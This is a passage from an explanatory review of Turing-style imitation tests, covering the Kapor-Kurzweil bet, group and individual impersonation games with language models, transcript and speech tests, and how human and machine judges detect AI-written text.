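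The best-known plan for a long test comes from a 2002 bet. The software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that one would. The $20,000 stake in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's foundation if Kurzweil wins.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out rules for a Turing test. Three judges each interview four candidates by text, one computer and three people, and spend two hours with each candidate. All four candidates may invent a life story, but the people may not use a computer to help them answer. The judges then rank the candidates from least to most human. The computer passes if at least two judges call it human and its median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the people.

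The ranking condition is hard to meet. A computer that no judge could tell from a person would finish in the top two of four only about half the time, or somewhat more often because ties count in its favour. Each session includes at least three such trials, but the general rules do not specify how many the computer must pass. They also do not require expert judges. A committee chooses the judges, with one member for each side and a third whom those two appoint.

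A trial of this length takes 24 hours of interviewing and yields only three verdicts on the computer. Showing that a machine is within 10 points of an even match in a three-party test requires 214 verdicts, or about 1,700 hours of interviewing. Each human candidate also has to type for six hours, and might sound as stiff as a tired confederate at a Loebner contest. Many short games are probably a better use of the money for studying brief contact with strangers online. Jones and Bergen see longer tests as a way to estimate how well a model could keep up a deception over time, as a long-running fraud would require.

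According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found Eugene Goostman lacking, posted a transcript of a conversation with it and expected a long period of dubious claims before a program really passed. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to forecast the bet, and in October 2025 they gave the computer an 85% chance of passing in time. In early December 2026 the bet still appears to be open, with no public report of a session under its rules. The fifteen-minute games in the 2026 study gave each witness about seven and a half minutes of the judge's time, one sixteenth of what the bet requires.

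## Imitating a member of a group or a particular person

A machine that passes as a person may still fail to pass as a rock climber, a Finn or the judge's oldest friend. These are harder to imitate because the judge can ask about things that few people outside the group or friendship would know. Sociologists had run tests of this kind with human impostors for about twenty years before researchers tried them with language models.

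### Outsiders and insiders

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans developed their version of the imitation game at Cardiff University. The judge belongs to some group, such as blind people or Christians, and types questions to two hidden witnesses. One witness also belongs to the group and answers as himself, while the other is an outsider pretending to belong. The judge has to pick out the real member. The judge, not the researchers, writes the questions. Evans, Collins and colleagues (2019) explain in *Groups and Individuals* that the judge decides which experiences a fellow member will share and an outsider won't know about.

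Collins and Evans designed these games to test for interactional expertise, their term for fluency in the language of a practice without the ability to carry it out. After years among physicists who look for gravitational waves, Collins found that he could argue with them about noise in their detectors, although he was not a physicist. He later passed as one of them in an imitation game. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reports that nobody could ask about mathematics or personal history, the researchers edited out obvious signs of style, and the judges had to concentrate on the substance of the answers. Collins therefore matched the physicists in technical conversation, as he claimed, but did not face unrestricted questions.

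Their boldest claim is that a person who has learnt only the language of a practice could, in principle, do as well as a practitioner in any test conducted in words. They did not really believe this, so they ran games with blind people to find where it failed, and were surprised when they found no such point. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) reports that blind players were better at imitating sighted people than sighted players were at imitating blind people. A likely reason is that blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives, whereas most sighted people spend little time with anyone who is blind.

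An impostor's success depends on how fluent he is and on how well the judges can use what only members know. Evans and colleagues expect outsiders to do well when they often mix with the group, and when its members differ so much that many answers sound right. In games about gender, impostors did worse when the judges and genuine witnesses played in teams of two or three. Evans and colleagues had predicted this, because a team can discard poor questions and is less likely to give an eccentric answer.

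An odd or weak answer from the real member helps the impostor, just as a dull human witness helps a machine. Arsal and colleagues therefore showed judges one answer at a time, always to the same question about crossing a street, and analysed the verdicts with signal detection theory. Showing answers singly removes the effect of a direct comparison, but using a fixed question means the test no longer measures whether judges know what to ask.

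### The identification ratio

Researchers who use the sociological game usually score it with the identification ratio:

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

A ratio of 1 means that every judge was right, −1 means that every judge was wrong, and 0 is what guessing would produce on average. In a recent Finnish test, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, which gives:

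(17 − 16) / (17 + 16 + 3) = 1/36 ≈ 0.03

Judges in that test had to choose a witness and rate their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers counted any verdict with a confidence rating of 1 as undecided.

If no judges are undecided, the ratio is equivalent to a win rate. GPT-4.5's 73% in the San Diego experiments corresponds to a ratio of −0.46. Undecided judges move the ratio closer to zero, so very different results can produce the same ratio. Six correct verdicts, none incorrect and thirty undecided give 0.17, even though every judge who decided was right. Twenty-one correct verdicts and 15 incorrect also give 0.17.

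The ratio can also change from one session to the next. According to Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game* (2016), an early aim of Collins's five-year European project was to find out how many players are needed for the ratio to stay about the same when researchers repeat the game in the same place.

### ChatGPT as a Finn

Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen ran the Finnish test in May 2026 and reported it that September in *Cultural Competence in Context*. Their 36 participants, recruited through Tampere University, played in Finnish against ChatGPT 5.2. Each participant judged one game while serving as the human witness in another. In each round, the judge typed a question, saw both answers together and guessed which was the human's. After at least three rounds, the judge gave a final verdict. There was no time limit, and games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes, but judges asked only about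 five questions on average, roughly the number of exchanges in a five-minute San Diego game.

Segersven and Henttonen had registered a prediction that the judges would do better than chance. Models have much less Finnish than English to learn from, and everyday Finnish is very different from the formal written language. Finns are also heavy users of AI, so they might recognise its style. In an earlier game with human players, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

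The prediction failed. The final ratio was 0.03, and the ratio for the 178 verdicts on individual questions was −0.02. With only 36 final verdicts, the 95% interval for the final ratio runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, so the judges may still have had a moderate advantage. The result also doesn't show that Finnish is as easy for a model as English, because the San Diego tests used different models and prompts and a faster format. ChatGPT 5.2 might have done better still in English, and running the same test in both languages would show whether it does.

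The model succeeded partly because some judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. In earlier games with human impostors, language had been the most reliable way to identify the impostor. Knowing Finnish slang doesn't help a judge if the model can use it too, so a judge facing a machine needs to know what machines can't do as well as what members of the group know.

### Letting the model write its own prompt

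In most tests, researchers write the persona prompt, so the result partly reflects their skill at writing prompts. Segersven and Henttonen instead described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt that would make a language model a believable imitator. The model proposed the persona of a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who is used to typing quickly on a phone. The persona gives short answers, sometimes forgets details or shifts opinion, and avoids lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly agreement. The researchers used this prompt in every game, adding only an instruction about length.

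This method makes the results depend less on the experimenter's talent for inventing characters. Another team could make the same request in Swahili, or for a test among nurses, and the results would be easier to compare. The San Diego researchers conceded that their models had not worked out for themselves how to play. Here, ChatGPT 5.2 produced both the character and the tactics, although its training data may have included published advice on the subject.

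The control is only partial. A model asked twice will usually write two different prompts, and this test used just one. If two models each write their own prompt, a difference in their scores could come from how well they wrote it or how well they played the part. This is a drawback for a researcher comparing how well the models imitate people, but less of one for a researcher who wants to know how well each would do unaided.

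The instruction about length is a bigger problem. For each question, the program told the model to make its answer about as long as the human witness's. Segersven and Henttonen wanted to keep length from revealing the machine, as it could have done in the Turing Hotel chats. But the instruction gave the machine information about the human's answer that no human witness gets about the machine's. If the person replied in two words, the instruction indicated that a very short reply would not stand out.

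Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge they don't know how much this helped, and suggest comparing games with and without the information. Researchers could also pick lengths at random from answers people gave in earlier games. This would make the machine's answers about as long as people's on average, without revealing anything about the current rival.

### The rock climbers

In the pilot study *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, Segersven and Arminen (2025) let rock climbers ask any question they thought would distinguish ChatGPT-4 from a fellow climber. The model passed in several areas of conversation but failed on bodily experience. Its answers had the slang and the facts but were not convincing about fear or the discipline of training.

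Finnish judges based only 14 of their 178 verdicts on a witness's bodily or physical situation, and those verdicts were wrong as often as they were right. ChatGPT 5.2 may be better at describing physical experience than ChatGPT-4. The groups also differ. Climbers share a demanding activity, whereas Finns live such varied lives that many answers will sound plausible, and Evans and colleagues expect impostors to succeed in groups like that. Because both the model and the group changed between the studies, we can't tell from them which mattered more.

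A single pilot study cannot show why ChatGPT-4 failed in the test with climbers. Robert French might have said that it failed because it has no body. But the blind players had little or no experience of sight and still did well at passing as sighted, so people can learn to talk convincingly about some experiences they have never had. Collins argued in the 1990s that computers lacked socialisation, meaning immersion in a community's talk, and that a human-like body was not essential. On his view, ChatGPT-4 might have failed because it had read about climbing but never spent time talking with climbers. Testing people who know climbers well but have never climbed would help decide between these explanations, because they have had the conversations without the physical experience.

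### Passing as a friend

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, November 2026) narrowed the group to one person. In its Personal Imitation Game, the judge knows whom she is looking for, say her friend Ana. She shares a chat room with two unnamed players, the real Ana and someone pretending to be her. They have up to ten minutes to discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. Personal questions unrelated to the problem are banned, so the judge can't ask what she gave Ana for her last birthday.

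The researchers first ran the game with ten groups of three people who knew each other well. Everyone took each role once, and the winning side received money. Judges found the right person in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), which is not distinguishable from chance. If people can barely tell a friend from an impostor under these rules, the rules may also explain much of a machine's success in escaping detection.

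The machine imitated the study's lead author. He supplied 434,085 messages from his conversations between 2013 and 2024, a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Before each reply, the program found the 50 passages of old conversation most similar to the current chat and added them to the prompt for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model had no extra training on his messages.

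Twenty of the author's friends took part, without knowing that an AI would play. In ten rounds, the AI and a friend both posed as the author, and the judge chose the AI in seven. In another twenty rounds, the AI played against the author himself, and the judge chose him in 13. Neither result is distinguishable from chance (p = 0.34 and p = 0.26). Even if the AI could beat friends 70% of the time, ten rounds would produce a significant result only about 15% of the time.

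At face value, the AI was less convincing than the author but more convincing than a friend, though the human baseline gives some reason to doubt the second result. Against the genuine person, human impostors won 13 of 30 rounds (43%) and the AI won 7 of 20 (35%), which gives no sign that the AI was the better imitator. The author was answering two chats at once during his rounds against the AI, which may have made him harder to recognise.

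Shared history helped at least one judge despite the ban on personal questions. The author mentioned New Orleans, where he and the judge had been to a bachelor party. The AI saw the same exchange but didn't respond to the reference. When the researchers asked afterwards, six of the twenty friends said they had suspected that a player was an AI.

### Acquaintances and strangers

All the judges in the Personal Imitation Game knew the person they were looking for. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much that knowledge helps by giving the same task to strangers. They used about ten years of a volunteer's private messages to build five imitators, all based on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Some were fine-tuned (trained further) on the messages, some looked up relevant old messages before replying, and others did both.

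For each of 60 questions, judges ranked the volunteer's own reply and five imitations by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Seven acquaintances, who had all been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, ranked the real reply first more often than any imitation. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, did not, and they significantly preferred one imitator's replies to the real ones.

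The imitator that did well with strangers looked up old messages but had no fine-tuning. With acquaintances, imitators of that type did worst, and those that combined fine-tuning with old messages did best. Evidently, a reply can sound like a plausible person without sounding like the particular person being imitated. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few judges and only one volunteer, but the reversal is a good reason not to use strangers' verdicts to predict whether a machine could fool somebody's friends.

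An earlier study, *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), supports the same conclusion. It fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett and asked him and the model ten philosophical questions. Knowing Dennett's work helped people identify his answers, but not reliably. Experts on Dennett picked his answer from a set of five about half the time, compared with 20% for guessing, while ordinary participants did little better than chance.

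In these ranking tests, nobody could ask a follow-up question. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) had 114 people chat for three minutes at a time with either someone they knew or a machine imitating that person. The judge met one witness at a time, and the study had no comparison group of strangers. Judges accepted the real person in 71% of chats. The best imitator, a small Llama model fine-tuned on the person's messages and given a searchable summary of that person's past, passed in 44%. The best model that used a prompt instead of fine-tuning, with the same kind of memory, passed in 25%.

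In signal detection terms, the judges' sensitivity (d') was about 0.7 for the best fine-tuned model and 1.2 for the best prompted one. Strangers judging ELIZA in the two-party test of 2024 also scored about 1.2. The judges and conditions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests how much harder it is for a prompted model to pass as a particular person than as a person in general.

Questions about current events or the witness's surroundings reliably exposed the machines, which had no access to live information. A model with web search could answer some of these questions, such as one about the latest Super Bowl halftime show, but it would still have to make up a view from the window.

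Shi and colleagues found that judges did better if they often texted the person or had more experience with AI. Even siblings and good friends had trouble if they rarely texted each other, presumably because they didn't know how the person typed.

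## Tests where the judge only reads or listens, and tests with machine judges

A judge who reads a finished transcript cannot ask questions and usually cannot see how long each reply took. Transcript tests are easier for the machine, but they reflect a common situation, since public conversations online tend to have more readers than participants. They also make it simple to compare human and machine judges, because both can read the same text.

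A reader can fail to identify the machine because the text contains nothing that separates it from a person, or because the reader overlooks a difference that is there. Zhao and colleagues call the first a failure of encoding and the second a failure of readout. A live judge can respond to the first by asking another question, which may bring out a difference that the earlier answers did not, but a reader cannot ask questions.

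### The same conversations, live and on the page

Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of live judges, readers and machine judges in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans in displaced and inverted Turing tests*. They took 500 transcripts from Jones and Bergen's 2023 online study, half with human witnesses and half with machines. Each of 109 psychology students read 50 transcripts and decided whether each witness was human. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged all 500, one transcript at a time.

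The live judges were right 64.8% of the time and the students 48.6%. As judges, GPT-4 was right 36.4% of the time and GPT-3.5 31.4%. The students judged the most successful GPT-4 witness to be human 78% of the time, but real people only 58% of the time. That gives a sensitivity (d') of about −0.6, so the students were detecting a real difference but drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

Against ELIZA, the students were right 85% of the time, a d' of about 1.2, the same as live judges achieved against it in the two-party test of 2024. Being limited to reading therefore seems to reduce a judge's accuracy only a little against a crude program but a great deal against a well-prompted language model. A likely reason is that almost any question exposes ELIZA, while it may take several well-chosen questions to expose a language model.

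Differences between the judges may explain some of the gap. The live judges had found the game through social media, whereas the readers were students working through fifty transcripts for course credit. Rathi and colleagues concede that they cannot separate the effect of who the judges were from the effect of only reading. The students also did worse on longer transcripts. Rathi and colleagues' explanation is that live judges could stop as soon as they felt sure, so short transcripts were more likely to contain a giveaway.

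### Six tasks and 72,191 verdicts

The largest study of this kind is *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026). Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI models on three language tasks and three vision tasks. In 72,191 tests, 1,916 human judges and 10 machine judges then said whether an answer came from a person or a machine.

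In the language tasks, people and models wrote a caption for a picture, gave the first word that a cue word brought to mind, or held a typed conversation of up to 24 messages. In two of the vision tasks, they named a picture's main colour or listed three things in it. In the third, people looked around a picture while a camera tracked their eyes, and models predicted where a person would look. Judges saw one item at a time, and half the items came from people. The results for human judges come from the preprint *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, and the judges' sensitivity in the last column is calculated from those results.

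| Task | People's answers called human | Machines' answers called human | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 67% | 54% | 0.34 |
| Word association | 58% | 53% | 0.13 |
| Conversation | 66% | 53% | 0.34 |
| Main colour | 55% | 39% | 0.40 |
| Objects | 53% | 37% | 0.41 |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 0.33 |

All the values are small. Word association gives the judge the least information, since the answer is a single word and many words are plausible. Captions and conversations give more, but judges did no better on them than live judges did against GPT-4 in 2024, even though many of the models were older and weaker than GPT-4.

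Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Judges spotted 60% of the captions by one program, ClipCap, but only 37% of those by another, BLIP. In conversations between two machines, they called Blenderbot, an older chatbot, human 67% of the time, slightly more often than they called the speakers human in conversations between two people (64%). When Blenderbot talked to a person, its score fell to 49%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that judges are more accurate when they can compare speakers than when they assess one alone.

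Telling judges that exactly half the answers were human made no significant difference, and neither did brief training with feedback. A group of 33 AI experts recognised machine answers more often than other judges did, but were no better at recognising human answers.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a live version, in which the judge used a phone app to question a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo. These judges were right every time. They could raise personal or technical subjects, and they could get the model to refuse a question and mention that it was an AI. When the researchers switched to a Llama model with its safeguards disabled, 28 judges played 188 games and made some mistakes, though they did better when they had more exchanges. The perfect score in the first test was therefore partly due to GPT-3.5's tendency to reveal that it was an AI, as well as to the judges' freedom to choose their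 questions.

### Good captions and human captions

Image-captioning models' success at passing as human had little to do with their scores on standard performance measures. One such measure, BLEU, counts the words and phrases a machine's caption shares with captions people wrote for the same picture. The model GIT scored higher than BLIP, but judges took BLIP's captions for a person's more often. Other pairs of models fooled judges about equally often but had quite different scores.

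A score based on human captions fails to predict which captions seem human, possibly because a bland caption made of common words overlaps with many people's captions without resembling any one of them.

The evidence for a general rule is weak because the comparison covers only one task and nine models. With nine models, even a correlation of 0.6 would not be statistically significant. In the object task, a program called Detectron had both excellent standard scores and the highest rate of fooling judges, at 49%. Still, the caption results do show that a model can improve on the usual measure without becoming harder to tell from a person.

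### Discussions with many speakers

In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) took real Reddit discussions among several people and had a language model write an alternative to each, under the same post and with the same length and structure. They told the model to behave like Reddit users but gave it no personas. Participants saw the two discussions side by side and picked the human one.

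The 203 participants who passed the attention checks gave 1,205 verdicts, and 61% were right. They were right 66% of the time when GPT-4o had written the imitation and 56% when Llama 3 70B had. Bouleimen and colleagues had predicted that Llama's imitations would be harder to detect, partly because its training data reportedly included a lot of forum discussion. They point out that the 39% error rate exceeds Turing's 30%, but guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

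Discussion length had no significant overall effect, though they had also expected longer discussions to be easier to judge, because one model writing every part has more chances to contradict itself or make the speakers sound alike. Readers did best with eight comments and fell back towards chance with sixteen, perhaps because they lost concentration, but only the eight-comment result differed significantly from the one-comment result.

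Bouleimen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with GPT-3 that found 59% accuracy. Paid workers imitating Reddit users wrote the human discussions in that experiment, so the similar figure does not mean that models have made no progress. The source may be somewhat easier to identify when the prose argues a point. In *A moral Turing test*, readers identified the source of short justifications for moral and other choices at rates above chance but below 75%.

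### Listening to speech

Speech gives a listener many more clues than text does. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine speech-to-speech systems, which take in spoken words and answer aloud. In a recording studio, 28 volunteers held conversations with the systems in English or Chinese, most lasting 20 to 60 seconds. Some prompts told the system to play a role, such as a friend back from a holiday in Europe. Listeners then heard the recordings in an online game and decided whether the second speaker was human. By September 2025, 397 people had given 2,968 verdicts.

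None of the systems came close to passing. Listeners called them human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for real people speaking Chinese. These figures exclude recordings in which a system admitted to being a machine.

To find out why, Li and colleagues had people rate the recordings from 1 to 5 on 18 features. The systems did nearly as well as humans at staying logical, remembering what had been said and pronouncing words correctly. They did much worse on the sound of the voice. Their rhythm and intonation were too regular, they stressed the wrong words or none, and they rarely hesitated, said "um" or audibly breathed. Their words expressed less emotion than people's did, and their voices expressed even less. They also agreed, thanked and apologised too much.

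Timing probably matters more in real calls than it did here. Li and colleagues evened out the pauses between speakers so that a slow network would not give a system away. They also discarded many human conversations with interruptions, which most of the systems could not produce. A listener on a live call could use both pauses and interruptions as clues.

The researchers made another 144 dialogues in which text-to-speech programs read both speakers' parts from a script. Listeners mistook these for human conversations about 36% of the time, a higher rate than for most of the interactive systems. A synthetic voice can therefore be more convincing when its responses are scripted. Listeners who knew AI well were right 78.8% of the time and those who knew it least 64.2%, a clearer benefit from experience than in the San Diego text games.

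### How machine judges go wrong

Li and colleagues gave the same task to nine AI models that can process sound. The models were right in 45% of cases on average, and people in 73%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%.

The test set contained 142 human dialogues, 144 with speech-to-speech systems and 144 from text-to-speech programs, so a judge who always answered "machine" would score 67%, ahead of all nine models, and one who always answered "human" would score 33%. Much of the models' poor average comes from their tendency to answer "human".

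GPT-4o's audio version is the clearest case. It correctly identified 96% of the human dialogues, but only 27% of those with speech-to-speech systems and fewer than 1% of those with text-to-speech systems, for an overall accuracy of 41%. Yet its d' for telling people from speech-to-speech systems was about 1.2, at least as good as Gemini's 0.8 and not far below the human listeners' 1.5. It could distinguish the two, but its threshold for answering "human" was so low that it labelled most machine dialogues human too. SeaLLMs-Audio had the opposite bias and correctly identified only 11% of the human dialogues. Voxtral Mini and Qwen2.5-Omni could barely tell human and machine dialogues apart.

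Changing the threshold would help GPT-4o a lot, but it would not have helped GPT-4 in the 2024 transcript test. GPT-4 called about 62% of the machines human and only 35% of the people. It used the two answers about equally often but tended to get them the wrong way round. In a further trial, Rathi and colleagues showed it 50 transcripts in succession and kept its earlier verdicts in view, without saying whether they were right. Its accuracy rose to 58%, perhaps because it could now compare witnesses. Rathi and colleagues describe this as equal to the students' performance, but the students' 58.2% was their accuracy on real people only, and their overall accuracy was 48.6%. With 50 transcripts, GPT-4's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 44% to 71%.

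None of these machine judges could ask questions. Researchers at Paris Cité University let machine judges ask questions in a study published in 2026 in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*. According to Müller's *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test* (2026), seven models, including ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each asked hidden partners up to ten questions and then gave a verdict. The partners were 20 members of the research group and the same seven models.

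Agarwal (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* that the judges identified the AI partner in only three of the 98 tests that had one. The other 140 tests had human partners, though Müller counts the three successes out of all 238. All three came when the AI had minimal instructions to hide its identity and write like a person. No judge identified the AI when it had detailed rules about personality, short answers and small mistakes.

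Three out of 98 would be consistent with a judge who can tell the difference but hardly ever says "machine". But the judges' stated probabilities suggest that leaning towards "human" wasn't the only problem, because on average they gave AI partners a higher chance of being human (88%) than real people (78%).

The judges' choice of questions may help explain this. They asked most often about feelings (14%) and memories (13%), and usually justified their verdicts by how authentic the partner's personality or emotions seemed. A language model can invent a childhood memory as easily as a person can recall one, so a judge who can't check the answer learns very little from it.

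### When machine judges beat people

Newer models have done much better at judging transcripts. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, the machine judge reads both transcripts from each of 557 San Diego games and must pick the human witness. The table also gives the accuracy of the people who judged those games live.

| Judge | All pairs | Machine without persona prompt | Machine with persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
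| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Live human judges | 55% | 69% | 40% |

The two models beat people who had chosen the questions themselves, but most of their success came against machines without a persona, including ELIZA, which they identified every time. Against witnesses prompted with a persona, they did only modestly better than chance, but still much better than the live judges, who were usually wrong. The format did not help weaker models. GPT-4 scored 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning 47% and GPT-3.5 40%.

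The best score, 89%, went to GPTZero, a commercial program built to detect AI-written text. It relies on the tendency of language models to choose words that a language model would rate as likely, whereas people are less predictable. GPTZero did about as well against persona-prompted witnesses as against the others, so a persona apparently changes the character and the slang but leaves enough of this statistical pattern to detect. It scored only 59% against ELIZA, whose replies are hand-written rather than generated by a language model.

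GPTZero was also more accurate when it judged witnesses in pairs. When it classified one conversation at a time, its accuracy was 77%. Signal detection theory predicts that an unbiased judge with that accuracy would get about 86% of pairs right, so most of the improvement comes from having a person to compare the machine with. A website checking a single account has no such comparison, and an error rate of nearly one in four would mean wrongly flagging many real people as machines.

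Zhao and colleagues found a similar improvement between generations of model, using short written explanations of why characters in a story behaved as they did. GPT-5 reached a d' of about 2.0 when judging GPT-5's answers, against at most 0.8 for people. GPT-4 had done worse than people on answers by its own generation, for which people's d' was between 1.1 and 1.4. Because each model judged only its own generation's answers, GPT-5's advantage may partly come from recognising its own writing. *Inverse Turing Bench* raises a related worry, that its best judges were released after the witnesses and may have seen text like theirs in training.

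Training a judge for the task helps even more. Li and colleagues taught an audio model to predict people's ratings of the 18 features of speech, then combined its predictions in a simple weighted sum. This judge was right 96% of the time overall and 93% of the time on text-to-speech dialogues, which were absent from its training. The same model trained directly to answer "human" or "machine" was right 57% of the time overall and recognised only 10% of the text-to-speech dialogues. Presumably it had learnt what its training examples had in common rather than what listeners notice.

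Zhang and colleagues trained much simpler programs by converting each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then fitting a boundary between the human and machine answers. The caption program correctly labelled 72% of the human answers and 83% of the machine ones, without access to the pictures. But the programs needed many examples. When trained on only as many as people had received in their feedback round, they did worse than people on captions, about as well on conversations and better only on word association.

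### Standing in for a human judge

Whether a machine can replace human judges depends on what the experimenter wants to know. A good detector is the better judge of whether a chatbot's text differs at all from a person's, and using one partly answers Hayes and Ford's complaint that a pass may only mean that nobody looked hard enough. But if the experimenter wants to know whether people would be fooled, a detector that notices differences people miss will give the wrong answer.

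In 1996, Stuart Watt proposed testing machines as judges to find out whether they recognise minds as people do. To pass his inverted Turing test, a machine judge must tell human witnesses from machines when people can, and be fooled when people are. GPTZero does not pass by this standard, because it catches persona-prompted models that fool most people but struggles to identify ELIZA, which people find easy.

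A machine judge with the same overall accuracy as people may make different mistakes. GPT-4 and the student readers of 2024 agreed on 56% of verdicts, close to what chance would produce. Blenderbot was the hardest chatbot for Zhang and colleagues' human judges to detect and the easiest for their trained program. An experimenter using that program to choose the most convincing chatbot would have rejected the one that convinced people most often.

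Machine judges are also worse than people at explaining their verdicts. Zhao and colleagues compared judges' explanations with the features of the text that predicted their choices. GPT-5's explanations matched those features only partly, and people's matched them better, even though people's verdicts were worse. An experimenter who wants to know why judges went wrong, as they did about the Shakespeare expert at the first Loebner contest, will therefore learn more from people.

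Detectors can also go out of date. In 2024, Rathi and colleagues tried a method that makes small changes to a text and measures how much they lower the probability a language model assigns to it. The method classified 69% of their transcripts correctly, more than the live judges had, though the researchers had chosen the cut-off that worked best on those same transcripts. *Inverse Turing Bench* applied much the same method, with the same small scoring model, to GPT-4.5 and the other witnesses from San Diego, and the method was right 46% of the time.

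## Style cues and rater expectations

Most judges in the San Diego experiments made conversation instead of setting problems. Jones and Bergen found small talk, such as asking about the witness's day or job, in 61% of the five-minute games. In 50% the judge asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences, and in 19% the judge asked whether the witness was human. Only 12% of games included a test of knowledge or reasoning like the sums and chess problems in Turing's paper.

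The most common reason judges gave for their verdicts was linguistic style (27%), as in "they had a typo", followed by the way the exchange went (23%), as in "witness B kept avoiding questions". Many judges reported only a gut feeling. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that Bergen said these were not the "math and logic problem-solving intelligence" he thinks Turing was imagining. Jones and Bergen suggest that because computers now excel at logic and arithmetic, people have come to see social intelligence as the part of being human that is hardest for machines to imitate.

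### Questions and reasons that went with correct verdicts

Judges were right most often in games where they tried to disrupt the witness, though few of them tried. They did worst when they asked about the weather or about human experiences. Models' training data contain a great deal of writing about experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so answers about them may be easy to imitate. Judges' verdicts were most accurate when the reasons they gave were how directly a witness handled questions or a gap in the witness's knowledge. For example, one judge said a witness didn't know "something that any AI should know".

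None of this shows that the questions caused the correct verdicts. As Jones and Bergen point out, judges who tried to disrupt the witness may have been more skilful anyway. Students also did better than Prolific workers with all but one kind of question, which suggests that the result depends on the judge as well as the question.

The machine matters too, because the accuracy figures pool games against very different ones. ELIZA often turns a remark back into a question, so a judge who complained that a witness "always asks question back" may well have been facing ELIZA, which most judges identified as a machine. The same complaint might be much less reliable against GPT-4.5. ELIZA's odd replies could also prompt judges to say odd things. To find out which questions work, an experimenter would have to assign them to judges at random and report the results for each machine separately.

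### Cues that mislead

In the Finnish test, judges who cited colloquial language always took it as a sign of a person, and they were usually wrong. *Cultural Competence in Context* reports 23 such judgements, made by 16 of the 36 judges. Two were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. In one of these exchanges, the judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One witness said not to stress so much about what others think. The other recommended starting exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin on turning 18. The judge chose the first as the human, citing only a missing comma and a colloquial verb form.

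Without those 23 judgements, the identification ratio for single questions would rise from −0.02 to 0.06. That is still close to guessing, so the mistaken belief about slang explains only part of the model's success. The ratio was −0.35 for judgements based on language of any kind, 0.14 for those based on a witness's memories, tastes or feelings, and 0.29 for those based on what the judge believed about AI's limits and habits. These ratios are rough, because the two researchers who classified the judgements agreed only moderately before discussing their differences.

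Readers relied on misleading cues even before ChatGPT. In Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman's *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022), 4,600 people read self-descriptions for job applications, dating sites and Airbnb, and judged which ones a language model had written. In the three main experiments, they were right 50% to 52% of the time. Paying them for accuracy or giving them immediate feedback made little difference. Readers agreed with one another slightly more often than they would have by chance, because they shared some rules of thumb, many of them wrong.

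To identify these rules, Jakesch and colleagues compared features of the texts with readers' verdicts and with the true source.

| Feature of the text | Readers leaned towards | Texts with the feature were more often |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | AI | AI |
| Repetition | AI | AI |
| Grammatical problems | AI | Human |
| Long words or rare word pairs | AI | Human |
| First-person speech or family topics | Human | Neither |

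Another group of readers marked texts as nonsensical or repetitive without having to name the source. A simple rule based on their marks identified the source 58.8% of the time, more often than the people who were trying to identify it. Readers could therefore see the useful clues, but those guessing the source also relied on useless ones.

Jakesch and colleagues then trained programs to predict readers' verdicts and used them to select AI-written profiles that readers were likely to judge human. New readers called 65.7% of these profiles human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that real people had written, which gives a sensitivity (d') of about −0.36. Selecting texts that fitted readers' expectations produced this result without any improvement in the language models.

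The particular rules have since changed. Readers in those experiments were slightly more likely to blame grammatical problems on a machine, whereas San Diego judges tended to treat typos as human. Polished writing now seems to raise suspicion too. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of AI-written survey answers, automatic checks flagged some respondents, and raters found those respondents' answers more polished and more detailed. This probably explains some of the raters' own suspicions. But a model can easily produce rougher answers, so this cue may not last either.

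A Czech experiment found that readers held false beliefs about how a more recent model writes. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 people pairs of passages of about 100 words. In each pair, one passage was the original author's continuation of a text and the other was GPT-4o's. Readers found the AI passage easier to read about 70% of the time, yet they tended to assume the easier passage was the human one. They also expected AI to sound static and formal. Readers who received no feedback were right 55.4% of the time overall, but less than half the time when they were most confident.

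### Two pictures in the judge's mind

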